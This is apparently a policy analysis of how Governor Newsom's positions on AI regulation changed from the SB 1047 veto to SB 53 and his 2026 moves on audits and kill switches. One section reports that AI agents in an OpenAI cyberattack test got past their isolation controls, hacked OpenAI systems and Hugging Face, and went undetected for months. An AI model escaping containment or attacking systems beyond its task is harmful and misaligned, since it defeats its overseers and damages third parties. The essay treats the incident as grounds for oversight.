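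Curi also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the two laws on independent verification that Newsom signed in September 2026, and that AI companies were already working on ways to shut down their models when Newsom took up the idea. If a measure pleases voters and the leading companies accept it, his support does not show which group he was trying to please. Decisions that the two groups judge differently are better evidence, so the billionaires' tax, though it is not about AI, is more useful than most of his AI policies.

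Jason Elliott, Newsom's former deputy chief of staff, offers an explanation other than ambition. He told NBC News that he had never seen an issue move as quickly as AI, and that every elected official's position should be evolving with it. He also said that taking a problem seriously does not commit anyone to every proposed solution. As a former aide, he has reason to defend Newsom, but the governor's own experts found that the evidence of danger had grown between the two bills.

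Either that evidence or voters' concerns would give a governor reason to become stricter between 2024 and 2026, but not necessarily about the same things. The new evidence mostly concerned what the most advanced models could do, such as help with dangerous viruses. Voters worried more about jobs, electricity and children. Newsom's speeches in 2026 were largely about jobs and inequality, as were many of the measures he supported, which better fits a governor responding to voters. But he also signed AB 1864, on screening orders for synthetic genes, an obscure measure unlikely to win many votes in a primary.

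Newsom will leave office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, will take over the budget. *Does Gavin Newsom have any regrets?* (Miller, 2026) describes him defending his record in November 2026 while preparing to run for president. As a candidate, he will no longer have to balance California's budget, but he will still need donors and votes. If he becomes much more willing to accept rules that would lower the value of AI companies, that will suggest that concern for state revenue had been holding him back. If he softens his position on regulation as he starts raising money for a national campaign, the donor explanation will be more plausible than it is now.

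## How the politics around the second bill differed

Between September 2024 and September 2025, Wiener wrote a less demanding bill, Newsom's office began negotiating with him, most of the leading AI companies stopped opposing him, and Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. Each of these changes could help explain why Newsom signed SB 53, but they suggest different motives.

### The governor's office joins the talks

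Wiener complained after the veto that Newsom's objections reached him too late to change SB 1047. A year later, in a statement for the California Governor's Office, he credited the administration's "partnership" with helping shape SB 53. Sneha Revanur, whose youth-led group Encode AI campaigned for the bill, said she was proud to have worked with Wiener and Newsom, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

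People usually thank a governor who signs their bill, so these statements are weak evidence. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, gave a more useful account when he told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office had taken part in the discussions that led to SB 53's last amendments, along with technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Critics were complaining that those amendments had weakened the bill, so connecting Newsom's office with them did not flatter him.

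In the veto model, a veto suggests that one side misjudged what the other would accept. If Newsom's staff told Wiener their terms in 2025, Wiener had little left to misjudge, and Newsom could sign SB 53 without having changed his mind about anything. The talks also partly fit the idea that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 to get a better bill, since a governor with that plan should have explained his terms the second time. But he should have done so promptly, and apart from the expert group, his only documented involvement came at the end of the session. A governor acting for the industry would also have sent his staff to the talks, so one would have to know what they asked for to tell these motives apart.

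### The amendments of August and September 2025

Legislators strengthened SB 53 in July before weakening it. The California State Assembly's July analysis describes amendments that required developers to state which abilities would make a model dangerous, disclose when a model had them, and document what they did about it. The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private whether bills reach a vote of the full house. The committee released a weaker version on 29 August, and a longer set of amendments followed on 5 September. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* had by then reported that legislators removed the audit requirement the week before, so that change was probably part of the August amendments.

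The table compares the July version with the final one.

| Provision | July 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue above which most duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | The attorney general | Only the Legislature, with advice from a state department |
| Theft or alteration of model weights | Report if it could create a safety risk | Report only if it causes death or injury |
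| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Sent confidentially to the state in summary |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries in the definition of a catastrophe | 100 | More than 50 |

All these changes except the last favoured the companies. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan had questioned Wiener about that number in a hearing, saying that a hundred "seems like a lot".

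It is harder to establish who asked for the other changes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), says legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but does not match the changes to particular opponents. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details. When the newspaper asked who had made individual edits, his staff replied that they were "unable to answer these questions". A later article in the newspaper about the bill's whistleblower provisions reported that in November he still seemed unfamiliar with significant revisions to his bill.

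Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that legislators raised the bill's revenue threshold partly at the technology industry's request. A Politico headline from early September, linked by KQED, described apparent input from OpenAI and others. Mebust said that Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had held discussions with the trade association TechNet. None of this shows which changes, if any, came from the governor's office.

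Judging from the Assembly votes, Wiener could probably have won over legislators without cutting the bill's maximum penalty by nine-tenths. The Assembly's privacy committee had approved a stronger version 10–0, and the final version passed the Assembly with well over the 41 votes it needed. Even SB 1047 had received 48. Wiener had more reason to worry about Newsom, who had already vetoed one of his AI bills. He may also have feared that the Appropriations Committee would quietly hold the bill back.

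In his veto message, Newsom had asked for severe consequences for bad actors, rules that could keep pace with the technology, and attention to smaller models. The amendments reduced the penalties, removed the attorney general's power to update the law's scope, and exempted more developers from most of its duties. If they were meant to secure Newsom's signature, they suggest that Wiener or the governor's staff did not take the veto message as a guide to what he wanted. They make more sense as an attempt to reduce the burden on companies.

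### What the companies said

Opposition to SB 53 was much smaller than opposition to SB 1047. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations registered against SB 1047. The Assembly committee's list for SB 53 has nine, four of which opposed the bill unless it was amended. Transformer reported that opponents were making their case mostly in Wiener's office instead of newspaper articles. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 who had since worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, told Transformer he was about 75% confident SB 53 would become law by the end of September. He doubted it would ease most people's worries about AI, but said it might still be worth doing.

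Anthropic's support was the clearest gain for SB 53. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because precise testing requirements could quickly become outdated. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments, and contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". Anthropic said it already did most of what the bill required. A law would therefore cost it little, and would stop competitors from saving money by disclosing less. The company also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, a power legislators had just removed from the bill.

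In *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter sent to Wiener that August, OpenAI opposed the first bill while stressing its support for federal regulation. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom. In that letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. He also asked the state to exempt smaller developers and reminded Newsom that AI companies were adding billions of dollars to the state budget. The letter did not mention SB 53 by name.

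OpenAI got part of what it wanted. SB 53 lets companies follow federal rules on incident reports instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules are about as strict, and signing the European code does not exempt a company from any of the bill's requirements. OpenAI still said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", Tech Policy Press reported. This partly supports Newsom's claim that he had worked with the industry without submitting to it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a year later the company asked the state for stricter rules.

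Meta, which had rallied start-ups against SB 1047, called SB 53 "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. Google took no public position. OpenAI had sent its letter before the last amendments, and OpenAI and Meta both commented favourably after Newsom had signed. Either the amendments had met most of their concerns or they saw nothing to gain by attacking a law that had already passed. If the amendments had satisfied them, the signature is weak evidence of Newsom's independence.

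Investors in start-ups were less satisfied. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz told reporters that SB 53 had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups but made the mistake of "regulating how the technology is developed". In *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025), the American Innovators Network likewise objected to regulation "at the model level", which it feared would lead to fifty different sets of state rules. Newsom had made a similar argument in 2024, when he complained that SB 1047 ignored how people use AI systems.

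The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed SB 53 in a joint letter, which the Assembly committee's analysis quotes at length. They argued that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size" because small companies could build dangerous models too, and they quoted Newsom's experts in support. They also complained that a $1 million fine was too much for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

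This was almost exactly Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, and it applied even more to SB 53, which used the developer's revenue as well as the model's size to determine whom it covered. His office was taking part in talks on the bill at the time and probably knew of the argument. He signed anyway, which is hard to explain if the objection had decided his veto, unless his experts had changed his mind. The associations may not have been sincere either, because few of their members would have welcomed a bill that covered every dangerous small model.

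The companies' positions support the theory that Newsom signs what the largest developers can accept, but not the broader claim that he obeys the industry, since the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress both asked him to veto SB 53. Fear of the industry's political spending alone does not explain his decisions either, because that threat was greater when he signed SB 53 than when he vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier. In August 2025, Meta launched a political fund in California, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed another called Leading the Future, both to oppose AI regulation. The large developers could accept SB 53 because its requirements were light, so Newsom may have been responding to the light requirements rather than to the companies' approval.

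### The change in Washington

Newsom wrote in his veto message that the federal US AI Safety Institute was developing guidance on national security risks "informed by evidence-based approaches". This made it easier to argue that California could wait for a better bill. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus to voluntary agreements with companies. Some safety work continued, since Lehane's letter describes an agreement for the center to test OpenAI's models for abilities relevant to national security. But Newsom could no longer expect the center to develop the basis for federal safety rules.

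Republicans in Congress also proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to a statement on SB 53 reproduced by Longterm Wiki. MultiState's July bulletin reported both the removal and Wiener's expansion of SB 53 into a broad transparency bill. If the moratorium had passed, California might have been unable to enforce SB 53. The threat continued in September, when Senator Ted Cruz, who had proposed the moratorium, introduced a bill that would let the federal government exempt AI companies from regulations, Russell reported.

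Newsom used the lack of federal action to justify signing SB 53. He told Clinton that California was an innovator "in the absence of federal leadership", and when he signed the bill, his office said it filled a gap left by Washington. The Associated Press' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025) also linked the signing to his criticism of federal inaction.

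This is consistent with his veto message, which defended state action if Congress did nothing. But Congress had not acted in 2024 either, and Wiener cited its "continuing paralysis" on the day of the veto. The president, however, had changed by the time of the second bill. In September 2024, Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, and Newsom could hope that Harris would win the election and build on it.

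Trump's election could have made Newsom more willing to regulate even if he would have signed a bill as light as SB 53 anyway. In the earlier illustration of the veto model, which uses invented numbers, the governor's ideal is 3 and existing law is at 0, so he will sign anything up to 6. Suppose that federal oversight had put the starting point at 1 in 2024. His limit, 2*p* − *q*, would then have been 5. When the new president removes that oversight, the limit rises to 6, because the alternative to a state law has become worse. But the governor still vetoes a bill at 7 and signs one at 4 under either president.

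Opposing Trump also benefited Newsom in a way that the model leaves out. Signing SB 1047 in 2024 would have set him against companies in his own state and several Democratic members of Congress. By 2025, some of the best-known technology executives had sat in the front row at Trump's inauguration, so a Democrat had less to lose by regulating their companies. This fits the explanation that Newsom was motivated by presidential ambition, but he would also have criticized Washington if he sincerely believed that the state should fill a federal gap.

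### The December order

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that directed federal agencies to challenge or override state AI laws. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025) reports that the order exempted laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. Critics said it also threatened states' federal broadband funding. The order was legally doubtful because only Congress can override state laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the state would wait for a federal action it could challenge in court. Andreessen Horowitz's McCune welcomed the order and urged Congress to follow it with legislation.

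Newsom accused Trump and David Sacks of "running a con". His office's statement listed state laws that the order endangered, including those that guide the development of frontier models and "safeguard against the risks of catastrophic harms". He had defended the state's record in September, in his office's reply to the congressional hearing on California's AI laws, without mentioning SB 53. Now the law was part of that record, and he would have found it awkward to say the state did not need it.

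The order came ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, so it can't explain why he signed, but it may have made him more attached to the law afterward. When a president attacks a governor's laws, the governor has a reason to defend them that has nothing to do with AI. In the same statement, Newsom still boasted about California's AI companies, so he had not stopped championing the industry.

### New York's RAISE Act

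In 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which, like SB 53, required the largest developers to write safety plans and report incidents. The version that passed the legislature was stricter than SB 53. It required companies to report incidents within 72 hours, including thefts of model weights that had not yet hurt anyone, and it let state officials read most of what a company removed from its published plan. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

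Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, faced some of the same lobbyists as Newsom. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator backed a campaign for a veto, and that Hochul had blocked earlier attempts to restrict the technology. She signed the act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order, once legislators had agreed to amend it. The amendments lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and brought much of the text closer to SB 53. They kept the 72-hour deadline and added an oversight office, which California's law lacks, in New York's Department of Financial Services.

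Hochul could reach this result with one bill because a New York governor can ask for amendments to a bill that legislators have already passed (MultiState, 2025). Newsom cannot. If he wants a bill changed, his staff must negotiate before the final vote, as they did in 2025, or he must veto it and wait a year. With New York's procedure, he might have signed a reduced SB 1047 in 2024. This suggests that his veto and later signature were a slower way to get a reduced bill, more than a change of mind.

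The comparison also weakens explanations that depend on Newsom personally. Hochul lacks his long friendships in Silicon Valley, and her state's budget relies more on Wall Street than on AI companies. Yet she also moved a strict bill towards disclosure and small fines. Industry pressure, or a dislike of heavy obligations on a new technology, could have produced this result in both states even if neither governor was planning a presidential campaign.

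But the two cases are not independent. Before Hochul decided, MultiState predicted that Newsom's signature would give her "cover" to sign, and suggested that aligning the two laws would help answer the complaint about a patchwork of state rules. She may have moved towards SB 53 mainly because California had already enacted it. New York also has no earlier veto to compare with Newsom's, so its experience does little to explain why he rejected SB 1047.

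### Two decisions and two that never happened

Separating the effect of the bill from the effect of politics would require knowing what Newsom would have done with each bill in each year.

| | Politics of 2024 | Politics of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** | Vetoed | Never tested |
| **SB 53** | Never tested | Signed |

Either the bills' content or the politics alone could explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. If only content mattered, he would also have signed SB 53 in 2024 and vetoed SB 1047 again in 2025. If only politics mattered, he would have done the opposite in both cases. More detail about the two actual decisions cannot show how much each mattered, because his office's involvement, the companies' attitude and the president all changed between them, and some of these changes caused others. For example, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it was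 lighter than SB 1047, and it was lighter partly because of talks with companies.

Newsom's decisions on other bills suggest that he would probably have vetoed SB 1047 in 2025 as well. Two weeks after he signed SB 53, he vetoed AB 1064, the strict bill on children's chatbots, and SB 7, the bill on automated firing, both of which he considered too broad. He did so even though Trump was president, Congress had passed no AI law, and the public was uneasy about AI. The evidence on whether he would have signed SB 53 in 2024 is weaker. In September 2024 he signed two disclosure laws, AB 2013 and SB 942, which suggests that he might have accepted a light transparency bill even then. But neither law dealt with catastrophic risk or had provoked a campaign like the one against SB 1047.

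## His later support for audits and shutdown powers

In 2026 Newsom took up several of SB 1047's provisions separately, though the legislature never sent him the bill again. In September he signed two laws on outside assessment of AI models, and a week later he ordered state officials to study mandatory audits and a "kill switch". In November his administration published recommendations, some of them stricter than the bill he had vetoed. If something identifiable changed his mind about these provisions, it may also help explain why he rejected them in 2024.

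Of the three steps, the laws have been enacted, the order binds only state officials, and the recommendations are not legally binding.

### A procurement order in March

Newsom issued Executive Order N-5-26 on AI on 30 March 2026, months before the incidents he would cite in September. The order required state agencies to recommend new certifications within 120 days. Companies seeking state contracts would have to "attest to and explain" their safeguards against misuse, according to *Newsom Signs Order Requiring AI Companies to Prevent Misuse* (Fredly, 2026).

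The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accused Newsom of adopting "the exact framework he decried in 2024". His veto message had asked for rules that were based on evidence and considered how people use a system. R Street argued that the order did not define terms such as "harmful bias" and "human autonomy", and gave companies no standard for judging compliance and no right of appeal. Software that summarises an agency's meeting notes would face the same standards as software that tries to predict crime. SB 1047 had at least gone through hearings and votes, whereas Newsom issued the order alone.

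The best answer is that the state was acting as a customer. SB 1047 would have applied even to developers that never sold anything to the government. A company can avoid the March order by refusing state contracts and still sell to everyone else in California, so the institute exaggerates when it warns of companies "losing access to the world's fourth-largest economy". The certifications also resemble SB 53 more than SB 1047, because companies use them to explain policies they have chosen themselves. And the order left the details to state agencies, which could set stricter requirements for a policing tool than for a note-taking tool. The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) says only that the state will "explore" stronger standards.

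This does not excuse the order's vague terms. Newsom had demanded an empirical basis for regulation in 2024, but he offered none for a test of "human autonomy". The order did not address the audits and shutdown powers he had vetoed, so it is weak evidence that he changed his mind about them. It does show that he was already placing new conditions on AI companies in the spring and presenting them as a reply to Trump.

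### Auditors without compulsory audits

Newsom signed the two laws on outside assessment in the second week of September. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets independent verification organizations apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for recognition. These organizations examine AI systems for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. They must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. The agency will also convene working groups to help identify safety standards. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry for auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. It also sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

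*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the SB 813 framework voluntary. *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a CalMatters article reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost, points out that neither law requires an AI company to use an outside assessor. A developer can therefore ignore both, and developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so. SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to pay for an audit every year and let the attorney general see the unredacted report. Newsom has so far accepted a system for approving auditors, but has not signed a law that makes frontier developers use them.

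Newsom's working group had suggested outside evaluation as early as March 2025, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), and McNerney's office says SB 813 carries out one of the group's main recommendations. SB 53 did not include outside evaluation, so the experts' advice alone was evidently not enough to make Newsom insist on it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the two bills. Curi reports that OpenAI changed its position on California's bills only in the week Newsom signed them.

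### The order of 18 September

A week later Newsom issued a second order, which he linked to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI gives its account in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to attack.

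The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) does not name the company, but it describes AI agents that defeated security protocols and hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". It also mentions individuals' apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), names the Hugging Face attack twice.

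To carry out the new laws, the order also gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedure for verification organizations, and until 1 December 2027 to meet its first duties under AB 1405. Both dates fall after Newsom leaves office.

The rest of the order asks for advice. By 16 November 2026 the agency had to report on whether four changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work:

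- placing verification organizations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers, to carry out periodic audits and evaluations
- having the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file independently verified
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with a verification organization checking continually that it works
- widening the incidents that developers must report to include a range of cases in which they lose control of a model

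The announcement describes one of these changes inaccurately. It says the state was considering whether outside bodies should "write safety plans" for AI companies, but the order asks only whether they should verify plans the companies have written.

The order imposed no requirements on AI companies. A governor can direct his own agencies but cannot create a licensing system or a shutdown requirement without the Legislature, so Newsom could not have restored SB 1047's provisions by order.

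At the time of the veto, Newsom wanted the 2024 working group to produce a science-based "trajectory analysis" of frontier models. The order drops the word "trajectory" and says the group's report rested on "empirical, science-based analysis" of the models' capabilities and risks. This describes the report more accurately than Newsom's original request did, because the group had not forecast AI's course. The omission also suggests that he no longer thought the state needed a forecast before it could regulate.

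### What the state recommended in November

On 23 September Newsom named four experts to advise on the changes, according to *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026). They were Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, who works on AI alignment and regulatory design; Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under Biden; and Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. The Government Operations Agency wrote the report after consulting them and the state's emergency services office.

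The new group had less than eight weeks, while the 2024 group had taken almost nine months and had published a draft for comment. The 2024 group had also started from an open question, whereas the order gave the new group a list of proposals and asked mainly whether they would work. The later report was less well prepared by the standard of evidence that Newsom set in his veto message, but it recommends much heavier duties.

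Newsom released the proposal in Washington on 18 November. Under it, the state would set baseline safety standards for every AI developer, as described in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Companies would have to undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

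Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), another reprint from CalMatters, reports that the shutdown power is for cases in which a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The state would license the verification organizations and could withdraw the licence of one that lacked expertise or independence. Officials might also assign an organization to each company, so that companies could not choose their own auditors. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. A surcharge on audit fees would pay for CalCompute, the public computing cluster in both of Wiener's bills.

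The table sets these recommendations beside the vetoed bill and the law as it stood in early December 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Law in December 2026 | Recommended in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above the computation and cost thresholds | Developers of models above the computation threshold; most duties also depend on revenue | All AI developers, for baseline standards |
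| **Outside audits** | Compulsory every year | Voluntary | Compulsory from training to deployment |
| **Control of auditors** | State audit rules, approved by a board | State recognition and a registry, not yet running | Licences that the state can revoke |
| **Ability to shut a model down** | Required | Not required | Developers of large systems must demonstrate it |
| **State power to halt a model** | Through a court | None | By direct order in an emergency |
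| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 48 hours for critical incidents |
| **Whistleblowers** | Employees and some contractors | Employees responsible for critical safety incidents | Also contractors and former employees |
| **Limits on AI that designs AI** | None | None | State may impose them |
| **Duty of reasonable care and damages** | Yes | No | Not listed |
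| **Identity checks on large computing customers** | Yes | No | Not listed |

The audits and the shutdown requirement have thus returned in a stricter form, but only as proposals. Under SB 1047, an official would have had to go to court to make a company switch off a model, and companies would have had 72 hours to report incidents, a day longer than now proposed. Liability has not returned, as neither the governor's announcement nor the CalMatters account lists a duty of care or damages for victims among the recommendations.

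The most surprising change is that the proposed baseline standards would cover all developers. This would address Newsom's objection about small models, which SB 53 did not address. The standards could also burden open-source developers, whom he had worried about at Dreamforce. The size of that burden would depend on the details of the standards, which the state has not yet written. Newsom's September order does not mention open source.

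### Would the vetoed bill have covered the break-in?

The break-in exposed a gap in SB 53. The law requires a developer to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A separate rule on deceptive models exempts tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's agents were in a cybersecurity test, although attacking another company was not part of it. It is arguable whether OpenAI had to report the incident, which is presumably why Newsom asked for a clearer definition.

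SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly. It would have required a report if a covered model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that the risk had demonstrably increased, but it could not have relied on the absence of injuries. SB 1047 was therefore more likely than SB 53 to cover the incident.

It is unclear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. A yearly audit might have found the weak isolation in OpenAI's tests, or might have missed it. A shutdown switch is useful only after somebody notices a problem, and according to the order, some agents escaped detection for months. This is a reason to combine a switch with incident reports and outside monitoring, as the November recommendations do.

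### New evidence

If the incidents changed Newsom's mind, he would likely have acted soon after learning of them and chosen measures that address them, whether or not the companies agreed.

His measures fit the incidents well. The request for reports on loss of control and the proposal that companies prove they can contain their models both follow directly from the Hugging Face attack. The attack also turned a risk that Newsom would have called hypothetical at Dreamforce into a demonstrable one. If he was sincere in drawing that distinction in 2024, one would expect him to accept heavier duties on AI companies once models had begun breaking into other companies' systems.

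The timing fits less well. On 10 August, the month after the break-in, the Governor of California (2026) announced a programme to strengthen the state's defences against cyberattacks. Newsom issued the order on audits and kill switches 39 days later, though he could have done so at any time. The date he signed SB 813 and AB 1405 shows little, because he had to wait for the Legislature to pass them. Still, evidence was accumulating all summer. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes several incidents involving agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, followed in early September by the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. It may have taken more than one incident to persuade Newsom.

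Newsom did not call audits or shutdown requirements premature in his 2024 veto message, which did not mention them. If he had no objection to them, he did not need new evidence to accept them, and his office could have asked Wiener to keep the audits in SB 53. He may instead have had an objection that he left out of the message.

### The companies' consent

If Newsom signs what the leading developers can accept, each of his moves would come shortly after they drop their opposition, and his proposals would leave out whatever they still resist.

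| Date in 2026 | What the companies had done |
|---|---|
| By late June | Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent evaluations of models every four months; OpenAI later backed a narrower version |
| By 2 September | OpenAI told legislators it was building automated ways to shut down its AI tools |
| Second week of September | OpenAI changed its position on California's bills; Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 |
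| By 14 September | Major developers backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down frontier development |
| 18 September | Newsom issued his order |

The first three rows come from Curi and the reports linked there, and the call for a slowdown is reported in White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Amodei also called for outside monitoring, and both companies said they would commit to it. Newsom openly connected his order to these calls. His office's announcement quoted him saying AI chief executives were "begging for regulation", and the order cites company leaders who had invited stricter rules.

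The sequence fits this explanation closely. Anthropic had accepted compulsory evaluations before the break-in, but Newsom did not act until OpenAI had shifted its position as well. The order's omission of liability also fits. If an AI company's agents break into another firm's computers, an obvious remedy is to make the company pay for the damage, yet the order did not ask the experts to consider it. Newsom may have thought existing law was enough. Two days before he released the recommendations, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attacks. But no court has yet decided whether existing law makes OpenAI responsible, and legislation could have removed the doubt.

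The November recommendations are harder to explain this way, because shutting down a model when its developer refuses to do so means overruling that developer. The companies still reacted mildly. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, who had helped lead Newsom's 2024 working group, said the company was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation. OpenAI's paper says governments should "enact safety and security requirements" and supports government intervention to control the pace of development. Neither comment amounts to accepting the shutdown power.

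The incidents were among the companies' own reasons for changing position. OpenAI's paper cites its investigations of the Hugging Face attack as evidence that the industry needs stronger standards. If the break-in persuaded the companies and Newsom at the same time, his order would have come after their statements even if he had ignored them.

### Rivals and voters

One would expect a candidate for the 2028 nomination to act when AI safety was in the news and other candidates were talking about it. Pritzker promoted his Illinois bill the day Newsom signed the order, and Harris called for a slowdown that same week. Newsom chose to release the November plan in Washington, and he called on Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum.

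Public unease alone does not explain why Newsom waited until September, since it was already widespread in May. He could have backed compulsory audits then if he had just wanted a popular measure against AI companies. Harris and Pritzker explain the date better, but so do OpenAI's change of position and the researcher's resignation, and all of this happened within about two weeks.

Campaigning helps explain why his proposals became so much stricter between September and November. He signed a voluntary system and then, as his term was ending, recommended a compulsory one. A sincere governor might do the same if he had learned more in the meantime, but Newsom also risked very little by making the recommendations, because he will probably never have to decide whether to sign the resulting bills, defend them against the industry's lobbyists or balance a budget if they reduce the value of AI shares.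 The recommendations are therefore weaker evidence than SB 813 of what he was willing to enact.

Signing compulsory audits into law would have been much better evidence of Newsom's conviction than recommending them to his successor, and he had a way to do it. The day before the September order, he told Politico that he might call a special session of the Legislature on AI. Kuang notes that the November deadline left time for one, and a bill passed in that session could have reached him before he left office.

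### What passes to Becerra

Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, but Newsom's term ends in January. His successor, Becerra, has promised to move quickly once in office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Becerra said in a written statement that he would work with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

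The quoted promise covers two of the main recommendations but not mandatory audits, auditor licensing or limits on AI that designs AI. Xavier Becerra's AI platform, *Artificial Intelligence*, is broader and vaguer. It promises "firm guardrails around real harms", including harms from AI that operates beyond human oversight, and a process that takes input from industry but "is not captured by it". Becerra also supported funding for CalCompute during the campaign.

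He will also inherit the two deadlines in Newsom's September order, though as governor he could change or withdraw the order. The state is unlikely to recognise its first verification organizations before the middle of 2027, and until it does, companies could not comply with a law requiring them to use one.
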